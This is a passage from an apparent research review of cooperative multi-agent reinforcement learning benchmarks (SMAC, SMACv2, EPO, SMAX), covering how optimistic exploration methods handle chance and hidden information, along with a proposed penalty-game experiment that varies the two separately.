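The timestep alone predicts the value of a battle to within about 12% on every map except 5m_vs_6m. This includes corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where no open-loop policy worked, so a small error does not mean that agents can ignore their observations. The error is probably small because Q_tot mostly reflects the remaining reward, which falls at a similar rate in every battle that goes to plan. But the choice between two actions can depend on differences in value much smaller than the error.

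### What this implies for ROE's results

Oh and colleagues present ROE as a way to handle environmental uncertainty, but almost half of its total gain on SMAC came from MMM2, a map where a team can do well by choosing actions according to the timestep. The gain there is therefore weak evidence that optimism works when outcomes depend heavily on chance. It is better evidence that optimism helps agents cope with one another's exploration or find tactics whose rewards come late. This is an inference from two papers, and neither tests it.

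Every deterministic task has a good script, but some stochastic tasks do too, so finding a good script does not prove determinism. In the coin version of the penalty game, the best policy is the one-step script "play a1", yet the coin can mislead an optimistic agent. SMAC is less likely to contain this kind of luck because its rewards come from damage, kills and victory. Luck that changed the reward much would also change which units were alive, and a script would soon fail. A more direct test would replay one fixed sequence of joint actions many times on each map and record the spread of returns, which would be entirely aleatoric.

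ROE also gained on the four maps that open-loop agents could not learn, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 on 2s3z, 3s5z and 3s_vs_5z. So optimism did no visible harm where agents need to react, but none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Open-loop agents may also fail on the four maps because a good fixed sequence of actions is hard to find, rather than because chance disrupts it.

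Other optimistic methods have been tested on even fewer of these maps. Zhang and colleagues tested optimistic ε-greedy on six SMAC maps, only one of which, 5m_vs_6m, is among the four. The two SMAC maps used for COE include none of the four.

Deterministic benchmarks inherently favour optimism, as distributed Q-learning's guarantee for deterministic games shows. They can test whether optimism overcomes relative overgeneralisation, but they can't expose optimism's main weakness, which is mistaking lucky outcomes for good actions.

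### Hidden information that matters

Agents in SMAC cannot see the whole battlefield, but this alone does not make the task hard to decentralise. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent sees something that

- matters to another agent's choice of action, now or later,
- is unknown to that other agent, and
- is impossible for it to infer from its own observations.

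In the tiger problem, what one agent hears meets all three conditions, because its teammate needs to know which door the first agent will open. Information that no agent can discover does not count, because it cannot help any of them.

SMAC has little meaningful partial observability by this definition. Units see farther than they can shoot, and the two sides start close together, so an agent can move up and attack whatever it sees without knowing what its teammates see. Meaningful partial observability also requires some randomness, because agents in a fully predictable environment could work out in advance what each of them would see.

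Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained MAPPO and its independent version, IPPO, with and without memory in 37 scenarios. Memory gave a significantly higher return in only 16 of them (43%). They also measured whether one agent's history helps predict a teammate's next action once the teammate's own history is known. To rule out statistical noise, they compared the result with the same data after shuffling each agent's actions. One agent's history helped in 26 scenarios (70%).

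The cooking game Overcooked provides a check on the measure. Teammates' histories helped in 1 of 5 layouts of the original game, where agents see everything, and in 9 of 11 layouts of a version designed to hide information. On SMAX, the fast imitation of SMAC, they helped on 6 of the 9 maps modelled on SMAC and 2 of the 3 modelled on SMACv2, the same share. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the SMACv2 redesign may not have widened the information gap between agents as intended.

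That comparison is weak because it includes only three maps of the newer kind. The measure also records whether a link exists, not how strong it is, and a scenario passes if any agent passes under any of the four training set-ups.

Tessera and colleagues found that memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) argues that in SMAX and two other benchmarks, either agents without memory match those with it or the learned policies hardly depend on observations. For SMAX, the results of Tessera and colleagues are compatible only with the second criticism.

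### SMACv2: random teams and random starts

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 so that no script could work. Before each battle, the game draws every unit's type at random. In the Protoss battles, for example, each unit has a 45% chance of being a stalker, a 45% chance of being a zealot and a 10% chance of being a colossus, so a team of five has at least one colossus 41% of the time. The enemy gets the same units, plus extra ones on the harder maps.

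Starting positions are random too. Either the agents start anywhere on one side of the map with the enemy mirrored on the other, or they start in the centre with enemies on all four diagonals. Units also have their own sight and attack ranges, and according to *AIR* (2024), each sees only a sector in front of it rather than a full circle. There are 15 maps, five for each of StarCraft's three races, with 5 to 20 agents.

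Ellis and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with three seeds. The open-loop agents did not learn a good policy on any map. With five units per side, the error in predicting Q_tot from the time step alone rose to between 18% and 33%, depending on the race.

QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half of their battles on maps where both sides had the same number of units. When the enemy had more units, they won very few, especially with 20 agents against 23. QMIX learned faster than MAPPO and was clearly better on two Protoss maps, but MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. IPPO did about as well as MAPPO, and QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps.

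When Ellis and colleagues removed SMACv2's random starting positions, MAPPO won nearly 100% of its battles with five units a side. Using only one type of unit also made the battles easier, while the new ranges had only a small effect. Agents without memory did worse but still learned reasonable policies. Ellis and colleagues conclude that SMACv2 is hard mainly because agents must cope with many different battles, and less because of hidden information.

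An agent chooses whether to flip the coin, but SMACv2 draws the teams and positions before anyone acts. If a good draw raises the return of every action by the same amount, an optimistic agent still ranks the actions correctly. The draw can mislead an optimistic agent when it affects some actions more than others and the agent cannot see it. Suppose attacking returns 10 if the unseen enemies are weak and 2 if they are strong, with equal probability, while waiting always returns 7. Attacking averages 6, so waiting is better, but an agent that ranks actions by their best quarter of returns will attack. The baseline results don't show how many such choices SMACv2 contains.

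### The extended partial observability challenge

Ellis and colleagues built a variant of SMACv2, the extended partial observability challenge (EPO), to add hidden information that matters. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. For each teammate, the game makes a single random draw, with probability p of success, to decide whether that teammate can see the enemy too. A teammate whose draw fails cannot see the enemy, even at close range, while the first spotter is alive. If the spotter dies, the next agent to come within range takes over its role and the game draws again for the others.

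Six agents fight five enemies. At p = 1, every agent can see each enemy in range. At p = 0.5, an average of 3.5 agents can see each one, and at the recommended setting, p = 0, only one can. To concentrate fire on an enemy at p = 0, the other agents must infer its presence from what their teammates do.

Ellis and colleagues also had to remove the list of available actions, because p made little difference when agents had it. They attribute this to agents weighting attacks heavily, since the list rules out impossible attacks. Without the list, agents can choose an impossible attack, but it does nothing.

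The agents came close to solving some of the battles at p = 1, while at p = 0 they struggled to reach even modest win rates. Results at p = 0.5 were close to those at p = 0. The gap between p = 0 and p = 1 was generally smaller for QMIX than for MAPPO.

### Optimistic methods on tasks with real chance

Few published experiments test optimistic methods in tasks with random outcomes, and those experiments are small. The papers that introduced DRIMA, EMAX and optimistic value functions report no SMACv2 results. Moves sometimes fail in Oh and colleagues' predator-prey task and in Lyu and Amato's small grids, but neither has an action that gives a larger reward when the agents are lucky.

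Methods that are not optimistic have been tested on SMACv2. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* trained agents to reach a goal state instead of maximising a reward. They learned faster than MAPPO and IPPO in battles with 5 and 10 agents, and their final win rate was higher than MAPPO's with 10 agents but lower with 5. *AIR*, which combines individual and collective exploration, also uses SMACv2. Tao and colleagues put their SMACv2 runs in an appendix, explaining that they were studying payoff structure, not chance.

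Shen and colleagues tested RiskQ on altered versions of SMAC and on navigation and car-following tasks. In one SMAC version, a single agent acts at random half the time. This is teammate uncertainty by the definitions used so far, but it affects the other agents as chance would, because training will never remove the randomness. RiskQ did better when it ranked actions by a risk measure than by their mean return.

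Danino and Shimkin provide the most relevant numbers. In their car-following task, two agents drive towards a goal while staying in sight of each other, and speeding causes a crash with some probability. They compared agents with no exploration bonus, agents with a bonus for the variance of an ensemble's estimates, and agents with a bonus for the ensemble's kurtosis, which is high when a few networks disagree sharply with the rest. In their predator-prey experiment with more random agents, the kurtosis rose by only 4%, while the variance rose by 44%. The table gives the scores over seven runs, with 95% confidence intervals. MMM3 is a harder version of MMM2.

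| Task | No bonus | Variance bonus | Kurtosis bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.00 |
| MMM2 | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| MMM3 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |
| Car-following | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |

The variance bonus never beat having no bonus, but it was clearly worse only on 1c3s5z. Open-loop MAPPO plays that map as well as closed-loop MAPPO, so the noise that made the bonus harmful there probably came from exploring teammates, not from the game. In car-following, where chance affects the reward, the variance bonus made almost no difference. That task has only one level of randomness, so its results don't show how either bonus would behave as randomness increases.

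### An experiment that varies chance and the penalty separately

A better test would vary the penalty for a mismatch and the randomness of the reward independently. The penalty game could be adapted so that (a1, a1) still gives a reward of 8, the team loses c whenever exactly one agent plays a1, and (a3, a3) gives +x or −x with equal probability. The average reward for (a3, a3) is always 0, so (a1, a1) remains the best joint action for every c and x.

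For an agent whose teammate plays all three actions equally often, simple conditions determine whether a1 ranks first:

| How the agent ranks actions | a1 ranks first if |
|---|---|
| Average return | c is below 8 |
| Highest return seen | x is below 8 |
| Average of the best quarter of returns | x is below 12 |
| Best quarter, after averaging the luck out of each joint action | always |

The first condition holds because a1 averages (8 − 2c)/3 and the other two actions average −c/3. For the third condition, the best quarter of a1's returns consists only of 8s. The best quarter of a3's returns averages 2x/3, because the lucky flips make up a sixth of all its returns and the rest of that quarter is zeros.

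Relative overgeneralisation therefore depends only on c, and the lure of luck depends only on x. Four versions of the game are enough to tell the main approaches apart:

| Version | Average return | Best quarter | Best quarter, luck averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4, x = 4 | finds a1 | finds a1 | finds a1 |
| c = 12, x = 4 | fails | finds a1 | finds a1 |
| c = 4, x = 24 | finds a1 | fails | finds a1 |
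| c = 12, x = 24 | fails | fails | finds a1 |

An experiment that changes only the penalty would cover the first two rows, where the two optimistic approaches look equally good. These predictions apply to the start of training, while the teammate still acts at random. Real runs would be needed to test whether they hold once both agents learn.

The same design works in predator-prey, where Tao and colleagues already varied the penalty. To add chance, a designer could change the reward for a hare in Oh and colleagues' version from 1 to either 1 + x or 1 − x, with equal probability. At x = 20, a hare gives 21 half the time, more than the 10 for a joint capture, although its average reward is still 1. In SMACv2, a designer could vary the hidden information by changing p in EPO and remove much of the chance by fixing the starting positions.

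Each method should keep the same degree of optimism in every version. Wei and Luke's best setting for lenient learning changed with the randomness of the game, so tuning for each version separately would give the method information it would lack on a new task. Twenty runs per version would detect large differences. If one method succeeded in 18 runs and another in 10, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.014.
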